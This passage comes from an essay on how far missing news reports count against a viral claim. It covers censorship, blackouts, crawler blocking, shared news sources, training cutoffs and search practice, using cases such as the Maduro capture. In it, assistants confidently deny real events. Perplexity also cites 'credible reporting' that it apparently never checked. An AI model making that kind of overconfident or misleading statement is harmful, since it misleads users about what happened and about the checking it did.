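Under censorship, the chance that an event would have been reported by now depends heavily on whether it leaves traces that the censor doesn't control. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, but Soviet television first mentioned an accident at about nine in the evening on 28 April, nearly 68 hours later. Someone in Kyiv who heard a rumour on the 27th and dismissed it because a nuclear disaster so close by would be on the news would have been wrong. The Soviet government could keep its own broadcasters quiet, but it could not stop the radiation from drifting to Sweden, where a nuclear power plant detected it on the morning of the 28th.

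Communications blackouts can also delay reports, but the length of the delay varies. The Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher on 26 October 2025, when most residents had no working connection to the outside world. Fighters posted videos of killings, and by the next day researchers at Yale University had published an analysis of satellite images showing what looked like bodies and bloodstained ground. The world learned of a massacre within about a day, although nobody could count the dead. It took much longer to learn of the massacre in Axum, in northern Ethiopia, where Eritrean soldiers killed hundreds of civilians on 28 and 29 November 2020 while phone and internet connections across the region were down. Amnesty International published its investigation, based on interviews with 41 survivors and witnesses, on 26 February 2021. Rumours had reached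 the outside world earlier, but for weeks an assistant looking for a credible report would have found very little. An assistant judging a claim from a place like this should at least check whether the networks there are working.

Remoteness can also delay reports, even when nobody is trying to hide the event. On 31 August 2025, a landslide destroyed the village of Tarasin in Sudan's Marra Mountains. The armed group that controls the area announced the disaster the next day, and estimates of the dead ranged from several hundred to more than a thousand. Without that group and its contacts abroad, the news could have taken much longer to get out.

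Ordinary local events often get only local coverage, even in a rich country with many newspapers. Cagé and colleagues counted a story as an event only if at least ten documents covered it, and two thirds of the documents in their collection belonged to no event. Only 20% of documents from local newspapers belonged to one, compared with more than half of those from national newspapers, radio and television. To find a report of a stabbing in a small French town, an assistant may need one page from one local newspaper, and a query in French that matches it.

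Sometimes journalists know about an event but the law forbids them to report it. In February 2022 a British official accidentally leaked a list of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the United Kingdom, many of them at risk from the Taliban. The government discovered the leak in August 2023, and on 1 September the High Court granted a superinjunction, an order that also forbids anyone to mention that it exists. The order lasted until 15 July 2025, and several journalists knew of the leak during those 22 months but could not report it.

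Voluntary secrecy can also last for months. On 14 September 2015 the LIGO observatory in the United States detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein had predicted a century before. Eleven days later the physicist Lawrence Krauss tweeted a rumour of the detection. The LIGO team announced it on 11 February 2016, after nearly five months of checking the data and preparing a paper. Formal embargoes, in which reporters receive a journal paper early and agree not to publish before a set time, usually last only a few days. In both cases, we should expect the people who know to stay silent if the rumour is true.

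Editors may also hold a story back until someone confirms it. Within minutes of the attack on Charlie Kirk, news organisations were reporting that he had been shot, but the public had no confirmation of his death until Donald Trump announced it a little over two hours later. A search during that time would have returned many reports of the shooting but no reliable report of the death, so d was high for the claim that Kirk had been shot and very low for the claim that he was dead.

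It took longer to settle whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was dead. The strike that killed him came at 9:45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *First strike itself took Khamenei's life* (2026). Iran's foreign minister told NBC News that Khamenei was alive "as far as I know" (WGBH, 2026). Israeli officials and Trump then announced the death, while Tehran denied it, as Ynetnews reported. Iranian state media confirmed it only after midnight, and Fortune (2026) had the confirmation by 5:41 a.m. Tehran time, so official confirmation took between 14 and 20 hours. An assistant shouldn't have given the denial much weight in the meantime, because a government at war might well deny its leader's death whether or not he had died. Attackers can confirm such an event sooner than the country they attack, as they did here and in the capture of Venezuela's president,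 Nicolás Maduro (see "Judging a claim from memory alone").

Deaths scattered across many cities, like the fall in world poverty, can go largely unreported while they are happening. In late June and early July 2025, extreme heat killed an estimated 2,300 people in twelve European cities over ten days. Doctors and relatives saw individual deaths, mostly of old people who were already ill, and few of these would have seemed newsworthy. The total made headlines on 9 July, a week after the ten days ended, when researchers in London published their estimate. Even this was quick, because the researchers calculated the deaths from temperatures and earlier mortality data instead of waiting for death records. An assistant judging claims about events like these has to look for statistics.

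### Index delay and blocked crawlers

Readers can see a new article on a newspaper's website immediately, but an assistant's search tool may not find it until a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages, has visited the site and the search provider has indexed the article. Google tells website owners that crawling can take from a few days to a few weeks. Search engines visit large news sites far more often than that, but they may take longer to reach a village newspaper. A developer can measure the delay by choosing newly published articles from a range of outlets and searching for each one every few minutes until it appears. The results should show the distribution of delays for each type of outlet, because an average over all articles would mostly reflect the big sites.

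Some articles never reach the assistant because the publisher blocks its crawler. Websites do this mainly through robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build its search index, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page during a conversation. If a newspaper blocks only GPTBot, its articles may be missing from a future model's training data, but ChatGPT can still find today's article through search. Many widely quoted counts of sites that block AI crawlers cover training crawlers, so they are of little use for estimating d.

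AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites of all kinds on 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt file it could retrieve, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 6.7% blocked OAI-SearchBot. It first published 25.2% and 16.2% because it counted sites that refused access to the file as blocking all crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found similar proportions among the top million sites in August and September 2025, with 10.6% blocking GPTBot and 6.5% blocking ChatGPT-User. Popular sites blocked more often, with 25.2% of the top thousand blocking GPTBot.

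News sites block AI crawlers much more often than the rest of the web does. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that somewhat under 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked them, compared with under 10% of the top retailers. The proportion also differs by country. Fletcher (2024) found that 79% of the most widely used news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, compared with 20% of those in Mexico and Poland.

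Estimates of how many news sites block the crawlers that matter for search vary a good deal. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the marketing software company BuzzStream, found that 71% of top news sites blocked AI retrieval bots. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported from the same study that 24 of the 50 biggest news sites allowed ChatGPT-User and 32 allowed the equivalent crawler from the AI search company Perplexity. FT Strategies, a consultancy owned by the Financial Times, found that 39 large publishers fully blocked GPTBot but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot. The 71% presumably includes every site that blocks at least one retrieval bot, so it probably overstates how many sites block any single assistant.

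Two assistants can also have different values of d for the same event, because publishers may admit one company's bots and refuse another's. In *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, Deck (2026) reports that the Journal now refuses all but about sixty approved bots. Three of those are OpenAI's, and OpenAI has a licensing deal with the Journal's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers, including Reuters, now refuse bots by default. Deck adds that compliance with robots.txt is voluntary and that some AI companies have evaded it, so these counts reflect publishers' requests, not exactly what assistants can read. Some publishers also block bots technically.

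Blocking matters less when more outlets carry the story. If 26 of the 50 biggest news sites block an assistant, there is a 52% chance that it can't read a story that appears on only one of the 50. An average of 15 outlets covered each event that Cagé and colleagues studied. If each of 15 outlets independently had a 52% chance of blocking the assistant, all 15 would block it for less than one story in ten thousand. In reality, one owner often decides for many titles, as News Corp has done for several of its British and Australian newspapers, so the true figure would be higher. Still, blocking will rarely hide a major event, though it can easily hide an exclusive or a local crime. Even then, a search engine may show the assistant a headline and a line or two of text, and some models answer from these alone (see "Judging a claim after a search finds nothing").

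Blocking AI crawlers may also raise f. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites steadily increased the number of AI crawlers they disallowed between September 2023 and May 2025. If unreliable sites remain more open, an assistant will miss some reliable reports of real events and see a larger share of unreliable reports of events that never happened.

### Why ten silent outlets may count as one

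Suppose an assistant checks ten newspapers for an event that it initially thinks has a 20% chance of having happened, and finds no reports. If each newspaper had an independent 50% chance of reporting a true event, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in a thousand. Finding no reports would then lower the probability that the claim is true from 20% to about 0.024%. But if all ten rely on one agency for such news and print whatever it sends, and the agency has a 50% chance of reporting the event, the chance that all ten would miss it is also 50%. In that case, finding no reports lowers the probability only to about 11%. An assistant that wrongly treats these newspapers as independent will underestimate the probability that the claim is true by a factor of more than 400.

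Real newspapers fall somewhere between these extremes. If each of the ten also has a 5% chance of learning about the event on its own when the agency misses it, d rises to about 70% and the claim's probability falls to about 7%. Silence from all ten is then much stronger evidence than silence from the agency alone, but still much weaker than ten independent checks would provide.

The French data suggest that news outlets usually depend on shared sources. Nearly 95% of the events in the study by Cagé and colleagues included a dispatch from Agence France-Presse, the national news agency. Only 32.6% of the text in articles about these events was original, and some outlets publish agency text automatically. An event needed ten documents to enter the study, which favours stories that an agency had sent out, so the 95% would be lower if smaller stories were included. In 84.5% of the events, the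 original information was already in the public domain, typically because a government, the police, a company or another organisation had released it. If the police have not yet announced an arrest, that alone may explain why no newspaper or agency has reported it.

To estimate d, an assistant should count the separate routes by which the news could have got out. A plane crash near a city has many, including passengers' families, the airline, the airport, the emergency services and people who saw the smoke. A company that has concealed a data breach may have only one, an employee or hacker who decides to talk. Journalists may not uncover the breach themselves, since only 7% of the French events came from an outlet's own original reporting and only 1.3% from investigative journalism. In late 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000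 and kept the theft secret for about a year. Disclosure laws can add another route. Since 2023, companies listed on US stock markets have generally had to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

### How telling silence is for five kinds of claim

The table applies this method to five kinds of claim. It assumes that the assistant searched in the right languages and that the search worked. The percentages show the probability that a claim is true after the search finds no reports, given a prior of 20% and an f of 0.05. All the values of d are judgements, because the studies above timed only events that people reported. The final column gives the cases or measurements behind each judgement. The last row doesn't cover claims that a result has appeared in a journal, because the assistant can look for the paper itself.

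| Claim | After one hour | After one day | After one month | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has killed a head of state | d = 0.4; still 14% likely | d = 0.95; 1.3% | d = 0.995; 0.1% | Iran confirmed Khamenei's death after 14 to 20 hours; North Korea announced Kim Jong Il's after two days |
| A stabbing in a small town | d = 0.1; 19% | d = 0.5; 12% | d = 0.6; 10% | Only a fifth of French local newspapers' articles belonged to widely covered events |
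| A massacre under a communications blackout | d = 0.05; 20% | d = 0.3; 16% | d = 0.7; 7% | Evidence took about a day to emerge from El Fasher; Amnesty's report on Axum took three months |
| A company is hiding a data breach | d below 0.05; about 20% | d below 0.05; about 20% | d = 0.15; 18% | Uber kept its breach secret for about a year |
| A laboratory has made a discovery that it has not yet announced | d below 0.05; about 20% | d below 0.05; about 20% | d = 0.2; 17% | LIGO took nearly five months to announce its detection |

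## Judging a claim from memory alone

An assistant that judges a viral claim without searching has only its memory. If it doesn't remember the event, how strongly that counts against the claim depends mostly on when the event would have happened. If an earthquake had killed ten thousand people in 2015, a large model trained in 2026 would almost certainly have learned of it, because thousands of documents would mention it. If the earthquake supposedly struck two months before the model's knowledge cutoff, the training data might hold a few news stories about it or none. If it supposedly struck last week, the model could not have learned of it.

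### Before, near and after the cutoff

The table applies the odds formula to the case where a model has no memory of the claimed event. The prior is again 20%, and the values of d and f are illustrative. Here, f is the chance that the model would produce a false memory of the event if it never happened.

| When the event would have happened | d | f | Chance that the claim is true, given no memory of it |
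|---|---|---|---|
| A prominent event, years before the cutoff | 0.95 | 0.05 | about 1.3% |
| A prominent event, in the last months before the cutoff | 0.50 | 0.05 | about 12% |
| Any event after the cutoff | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Tests of recall show the same pattern. *TiEBe* (2025) asked language models about notable events around the world. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, the period in which the models' training data ended. *LLMLagBench*, which scores answers about news stories from 0 to 2, shows that the drop can begin almost two years before a model's training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from the next 22 months, and 0.05 after that. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in those periods.

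The thinning also appears with new words, which can be dated by the year they first appeared. *KoAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Korean words collected from the web. The model got 69% right for words from 2020, 42% for words from 2025 and 26% for words from 2026, although some of the newest words may have appeared after its training data ended. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found a similar effect in models trained on historical text. It measured how improbable each model rated descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and the improbability began to rise for events shortly before the model's cutoff.

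Even for events years before the cutoff, a model's failure to recall an event is good evidence against a claim only if the model is large enough that it would have retained the event. On LLMLagBench's older questions, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 1.11, while the 4-billion-parameter version averaged only 0.36. A developer who puts a small model on a phone should assume a much lower d for its memory, even for widely reported events.

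A model's memory is of little use for judging whether an event happened after its training cutoff. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to label claims true, false or unknown, and compared results for claims from before 2024 with results for claims from 2025. It scored how well the labels matched the truth, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than guessing. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.41 on the older claims to −0.02 on the newer ones, yet it still labelled 71% of the newer claims true or false. Four other models also scored close to zero on the newer claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 0.29, perhaps because some false stories are recognisable from general knowledge.

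Many viral posts about recent events also include older history, which a model's memory can help check. Suppose a post says that a tunnel in the Alps collapsed this morning, fourteen years after an earlier collapse there killed 300 people. A large model can't tell from memory whether the tunnel collapsed this morning, but it would almost certainly recall a disaster on that scale from 2012. If it doesn't, the post is probably wrong about the history, which is a reason to trust the rest of it less.

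### Why the boundary is hard to find

To use these values of d, an assistant has to know its cutoff and today's date, and it can be wrong about both.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to distrust a developer's stated cutoff. It studies tests in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. These tests are fair only if the model has not learned the outcomes. Developers publish a cutoff to warn users that the model's information about later events may be unreliable, but they do not promise that it learned nothing after that date. The cutoff may cover only pretraining, while post-training data collected later adds some newer facts. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff.

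Their main example is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that it had no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that this may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit. If the model had learned the date in training, its first answer came from a post-training habit and was not evidence of what it remembered. TiEBe also found that a Brazilian model, Sabiá-3, refused to answer unusually often, even about events well before its cutoff.

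Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, in case the model's knowledge extends past it. Anyone who treats a model's lack of memory as evidence against a claim needs a margin before the cutoff, because the model's knowledge may end earlier than the date implies. According to LLMLagBench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a declared cutoff of July 2024, but its answers got sharply worse for events from September 2023 onward. If its developers had let it dismiss claims about events up to July 2024 because it had no memory of them, it would have wrongly dismissed many true claims about the last ten months of that period.

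A mistake about today's date does more damage, since it can make the model treat last week as a period its training data covers. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested which year models implicitly treat as the present. They gave each model the phrase "In 1960 there", varied the year, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense, such as "was", or in the present or future, such as "is" or "will". The model's implicit present is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. Post-trained models that were asked directly for the current year also gave one close to their cutoff.

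Putting a different year in the prompt changed the year the models stated 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses only 1.7% of the time. So a model can correctly give the year as 2026 while still completing sentences as if it were 2023. The experiment tested only verb tenses in small open models, so it is only weak evidence that a date in the system prompt may not fully correct how an assistant judges the news. A model that wrongly treats its memory as covering last week will use a d of 0.95 instead of the true value of 0, and will wrongly lower a claim's probability from 20% to 1.3%.

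### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Donald Trump announced the capture on social media a few hours later. Venezuela's vice president said the government did not know where Maduro was and demanded proof that he was alive. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported all of this for the Associated Press in *Trump captures Maduro after ‘large-scale strike’ on Venezuela*, and Fortune's copy is timestamped 8:35 a.m. Eastern.

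A little before nine, WIRED asked four assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. They were the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, plus Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers. Gemini answered correctly. Claude balked at first, then searched the web and corrected itself. ChatGPT and Perplexity denied the event at length. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces their answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," said Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had caused the confusion. Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025".

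WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the ChatGPT model it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed the same limitation in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, arguing that language models are stuck at the time of their training and that companies add everything else on top with mixed success.

The Tow Center's article in CJR disputes this diagnosis. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT WIRED's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the article concludes that the software failed to trigger a search on the morning of the attack. It calls this a product defect, since OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search when a question calls for it. It also objects that WIRED's advice to remember that assistants may be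 "stuck in the past" makes users responsible for routing decisions they can't see.

The retest is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI may have changed something before it. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED's test, and suspected that the company had already patched the problem. A failure to search may not fully explain the error either, since ChatGPT drew on news articles in a test by Republic World (2026) on 5 January and still rejected the premise. The better evidence for the Tow Center's view is that Claude and Gemini also had knowledge cutoffs and both answered correctly that morning, so a cutoff doesn't force an assistant to deny the news. The following month, the best chatbots in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* correctly answered about 95% of questions about same-day news.

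WIRED was right about why the model had no memory of the capture, and the Tow Center was probably right about why nothing supplied the missing information. Neither explains why ChatGPT said "That didn't happen" instead of saying that it didn't know. Its training data ended fifteen months before the attack, so d was zero and its lack of any memory of the event was not evidence. Perplexity's answer is stranger, because it gave "late 2025" as the date of its information and still used that information to deny an event in 2026. Its appeal to "credible reporting" also implied that it had checked the news, although the Associated Press had already published the story.

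Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, something about the wording or context led the system to spend less computation on the question, so the answer may have come from stale data. If the system flagged the question because it sounded outlandish, it should have spent more computation on it instead, since a search would be very informative for an outlandish claim about a head of state and a wrong denial would be very embarrassing.

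Some suspicion was reasonable that morning. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that Google's AI tools had produced some of the most widely shared pictures. An assistant could have correctly told a user that one of these pictures was fake. But it would have been wrong to conclude that the capture was fake too, because people also make fake pictures of real events, especially when no official pictures are available.

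The old training data would also have distorted the assistant's initial sense of how likely the capture was. By January 2026 the United States had built up its forces near Venezuela for months and attacked 35 boats, killing at least 115 people. The CIA had carried out a drone strike on a Venezuelan dock the week before. The capture would still have surprised someone who had followed these events, but less than it would have surprised someone who had last read the news in September 2024. The older its training data is, the less confident an assistant working from memory should be about what is likely.

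### When a claim only sounds impossible

An assistant without search can still reject some claims about events after its training cutoff. If a post says that a mathematician has found an even prime number greater than 2, the assistant can safely answer "no", because any larger even number is divisible by 2. It can also reject a post that says an engineer has built a machine that produces more energy than it takes in. The assistant doesn't need to rely on an absence of reports in either case, because the prior is close to zero when a claim conflicts with facts that could not have changed since the training data ended.

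Maduro's capture was different because it required only that the world had changed. Nothing a model knew about 2024 ruled out an attack in 2026. An assistant can therefore usefully ask whether a claim requires its old knowledge to have been wrong all along or only to be out of date. In either case, having no memory of the event isn't evidence about whether it happened. If the claim merely sounds astonishing, the assistant should say that it has a low prior, but should not present its surprise as a finding about what happened.

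The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this. It is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Many people had wrongly claimed to have proved it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists a claimed proof from 2008 and a story from the same year about prominent mathematicians rebuking it. A rumour in August 2026 that AI had solved the problem was also false. Howlett explained in Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem.

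Three months later the claim was true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checking programs had confirmed the steps were valid.

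Suppose a user had asked about the proof on the Friday, and the assistant had no search and a training cutoff in May. Based on the history of failed attempts, it might have given the claim a prior of one in a thousand. With d at zero, having no memory of a proof would not change that figure. Now suppose the user adds that independent mathematicians have checked the proof by computer, and the assistant can confirm this. If such a check is 100,000 times as likely when the proof is sound as when it is not, the odds rise to about 100 to 1 in favor, or 99%. The assistant would have been right to respond to the low prior by asking for unusually strong evidence, which existed within a day.

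The mathematician Kit Yates responded well on the day of the announcement in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), under the heading "Huge news, if true". He noted that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted one, but that Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. He told readers that the claim was astonishing, why it might still be right, and what would settle it.

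One in a thousand was probably too low by November anyway, because OpenAI had published a solution to another famous open problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, which made a further breakthrough more likely. A model with a May cutoff could not have taken this into account. A model with a cutoff in early autumn could have learned from the August articles that the rumour about the Riemann hypothesis was false, and might have repeated that correction when the same words circulated again in November. A fact-check applies to the claim at the time of writing, so an assistant that recalls one should compare its date with the date of the new claim.

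### How facts go out of date

In the Riemann case, a model's memory would have contained many statements that the hypothesis was unproved, all of them true when written. Even websites can be out of date. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, noted that hours after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. ChatGPT made a similar mistake about Maduro. It had learned that he was president and used this as evidence that nobody had captured him.

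How far to trust an old fact depends on how often facts of that kind change. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the world's heads of government leave office each year, and that departures are equally likely at any time. If a model remembers that someone was prime minister at its cutoff, the chance that they still are t years later is

P(still in office) = (1 − 0.20)^t = 0.8^t.

This gives 89% after six months, 80% after a year and 51% after three years. It gives about 68% for a model whose memory is 21 months old, as Claude Haiku 4.5's was in the November 2026 example. If that model listed the heads of government of fifty countries from memory, about sixteen answers would be wrong, and it could not identify them.

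When a post gives an unfamiliar name for someone in office, the office may have changed hands since the model's cutoff. Suppose a user asks whether Prime Minister Okafor has closed the border, but the prime minister in the model's training data is Lind. If the model's knowledge is 21 months old, there is a 32% chance that Lind has left office, even before taking the post into account. People also seldom get the name of their own prime minister wrong, so the post makes a change of government more likely. The assistant should say who held the office at its cutoff and that this may have changed, rather than treat the unfamiliar name as a sign that the story is invented.

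The formula describes a leader about whom nobody has made a startling claim. At a turnover of 20% a year, a president who was in office two months ago has about a 96% chance of still being there. Perplexity's information about Maduro may have been about that old, so "he is probably still president" would have been a reasonable answer to someone who was just curious. But WIRED asked why the United States had captured him. People ask that much more often when a president has been captured than when he has not, so the question should have lowered the 96%.

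Assuming a constant rate of change is also too simple when a model knows what was due to happen. If a country scheduled an election for three months after the cutoff, much of the risk of a change falls around that date. The prime minister the model remembers is a fairly safe answer before the election but a poor one soon after. If the constitution barred a president from another term, a model can work out from memory alone that someone else should be in office once that term has ended, though it may not know who.

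Other facts change at different rates. A country's capital hardly ever changes, while a share price may be out of date within minutes. Whether someone is alive falls in between. LLMLagBench gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025 at the age of 76. A model trained on earlier data might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025", a sensible inference from what it had learned, but wrong. If we assume that 4% of men his age die each year, a model that presumed they were all still alive would be right about 96% of them after a year. But that figure applies to a randomly chosen man of 76, not to one a user is asking about because of a post about his death.

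Users also do not always realise that a question depends on the date. The same paper describes asking Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not mention that its information might be out of date, although the European Union had set its limit at exactly that level in February 2024. Someone who asks whether a viral warning about lead is exaggerated may not know that the answer can change, as they would if they asked whether a president was still in office. A confident "yes" based on outdated information would give them no reason to check.

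## Judging a claim after a search finds nothing

How strongly an empty search counts against a claim depends on how the assistant searched. Suppose a post says that a ferry sank last night off the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, drowning forty people. An assistant searches for "ferry sinks Indonesia" and skims ten results. It sees only older accidents and tells the user that no ferry sank, though this search could easily have missed a real sinking.

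The table shows the six steps of a better procedure and how each affects the detection probability, d, using the chain of links from "How to estimate whether an event would have been reported by now". The numbers are illustrative and are based on a 94% chance that a credible outlet has reported the sinking if it happened, and at first a 90% chance that the search provider has indexed a report. The last column again uses a prior of 20% and an f of 0.05.

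| Step | Link that improves | d | Chance that the claim is true if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty search: one vague English query, snippets only | – | 0.27 | 16% |
| 1. Fix the place and time | Retrieved: 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.34 | 15% |
| 2. Name the sources that would carry the story | Retrieved: 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.41 | 14% |
| 3. Search in the local language | Retrieved: 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.61 | 9% |
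| 4. Open the pages | Read: 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.72 | 7% |
| 5. Run a control search for a comparable real event | None, but it tests the estimates above | 0.72 if the control succeeds | 7% |
| 6. Search again the next day | Indexed: 0.9 to 0.98 | 0.79 | 5% |

The main benefit of the extra work is a better chance of finding a report if the ferry really sank. The full procedure has a nearly four in five chance of finding one, compared with about one in four for the hasty search.

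### Looking for the right event in the right place

The search "ferry sinks Indonesia" matches decades of accidents, so a fresh report may sit far down the results. Adding the island, the date and the ship's name, if the post gives them, moves the report nearer the top. These details also keep f down, because they stop the assistant from taking a report of an earlier sinking as confirmation. Searches for people need the same care, because different people can share a name. PPC Land describes how Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, declared the American humorist Dave Barry dead. When Barry complained, the summary replaced his career with details about another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester who had died.

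The assistant should then name the sources that would report the event, before looking at any results. For the ferry, these include Indonesia's search and rescue agency, the national news agency Antara and the newspapers in Sulawesi's larger towns. The assistant can search their sites directly. Listing the sources first also stops it from deciding afterwards that whatever it searched was enough. If it can't think of anyone who would report the event, d is low and more searching won't raise it much.

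Those newspapers write in Indonesian, so the third step is to search for "kapal tenggelam" (ship sinks) along with the place. In the table, this raises d more than any other step, and it is probably the step an assistant talking to an English speaker is most likely to skip.

Skipping these steps can lead a model to call a true video fake. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o judge each video twice, once by looking for signs of manipulation and once by searching the web. A small trained model then combined the two verdicts. One Chinese video reported a real accident in which a man fell at a construction site and a steel rod pierced him from the armpit to the back of the head. For the web check, GPT-4o sent three queries, which the paper prints in English, including "Rebar Through the Brain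 Rescue". None of them named a city, a hospital or a date. When no matching news came back, the model could have searched further, but it cited the lack of mainstream coverage and called the video fake.

Luo and colleagues describe this as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and list what the model did not account for. English-language media may not cover such accidents, local outlets may use different terms, and the system's date limits may have excluded the relevant pages. It also received only five snippets per query.

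The same reasoning gave the right answer about a video that supposedly showed an asteroid striking the moon. The model searched, found no credible reports and called the video fake. Astronomers worldwide would have noticed such an impact, so d was close to 1. For an injury on one building site, d was perhaps a tenth of that. The model gave almost the same explanation for both verdicts, and neither explanation addressed how likely a report would have been if the event had happened.

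The construction accident was probably not a rare mistake. By the paper's counts, the searching model called 95 of 238 real Chinese videos fake, and 101 of 200 real English ones. More than half of the English videos it called fake were real. The counts don't show how many of these errors came from missing reports rather than misleading ones. The small trained model corrected many of these errors, leaving 54 real Chinese videos and 22 real English ones wrongly labelled. But it had learned from labelled videos in the same two collections, and an assistant judging a new viral claim has no model trained that way to correct it.

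### Opening the pages

A search tool usually returns a title, a link and a snippet of text for each result, and the assistant has to open the page to read the rest. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often models skip this step and how skipping it affects their answers. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models. The facts covered drug labels, company revenues, athletes' clubs, deaths, senior company officers and the classification of chemicals as carcinogens. Each had an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers could tell when a model had given the old answer.

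The first test used GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own live web search. The second used Luna and six open-weight configurations with a fixed list of ten results for each fact, always including a page with the right answer. The six were GLM-5.3-Flash, two sizes of gpt-oss, Qwen3-8B, and Gemma 4 31B with and without reasoning.

In one task, models judged whether a claim was accurate. Each claim gave either the current value or the outdated one. Without search, the models were right on 46% to 58% of the claims they agreed to judge, about the same as guessing. Searching the fixed lists raised that figure by 27 to 42 percentage points, and Luna with live search reached 97.5%. For claims about recent changes, whether a model searches therefore matters far more than what it does afterward.

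But the models often read only the search snippets. With live search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its episodes. In one of them, on 8 August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

With the fixed lists, answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The gap was widest for athletes' clubs, at 20.2% versus 2.1% among the open-weight models. These figures partly reflect differences between models, because some skip pages more often than others. Qwen3-8B, the smallest, opened no page in 76% of its episodes and was also the least accurate on plain questions.

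A more direct test used fifty claims that an athlete still played for a former club. When working from the search results, Gemma without reasoning accepted 14 of the fifty, all without opening any of them. When the researchers put the athlete's Wikipedia page into the prompt, it accepted none. The smaller gpt-oss model went from 11 errors in 47 answers to one in fifty. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors to 8 out of 49.

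Search snippets mentioned a person's death in 39 of 43 cases, but gave the new wording of a drug label in only 5 of 62. An assistant that read only the snippets would have found no trace of the other 57 label changes, all of which were real. Skipping the full pages is therefore much more likely to make an assistant miss a paragraph deep in a long document than the death of a famous person.

### When old answers beat new evidence

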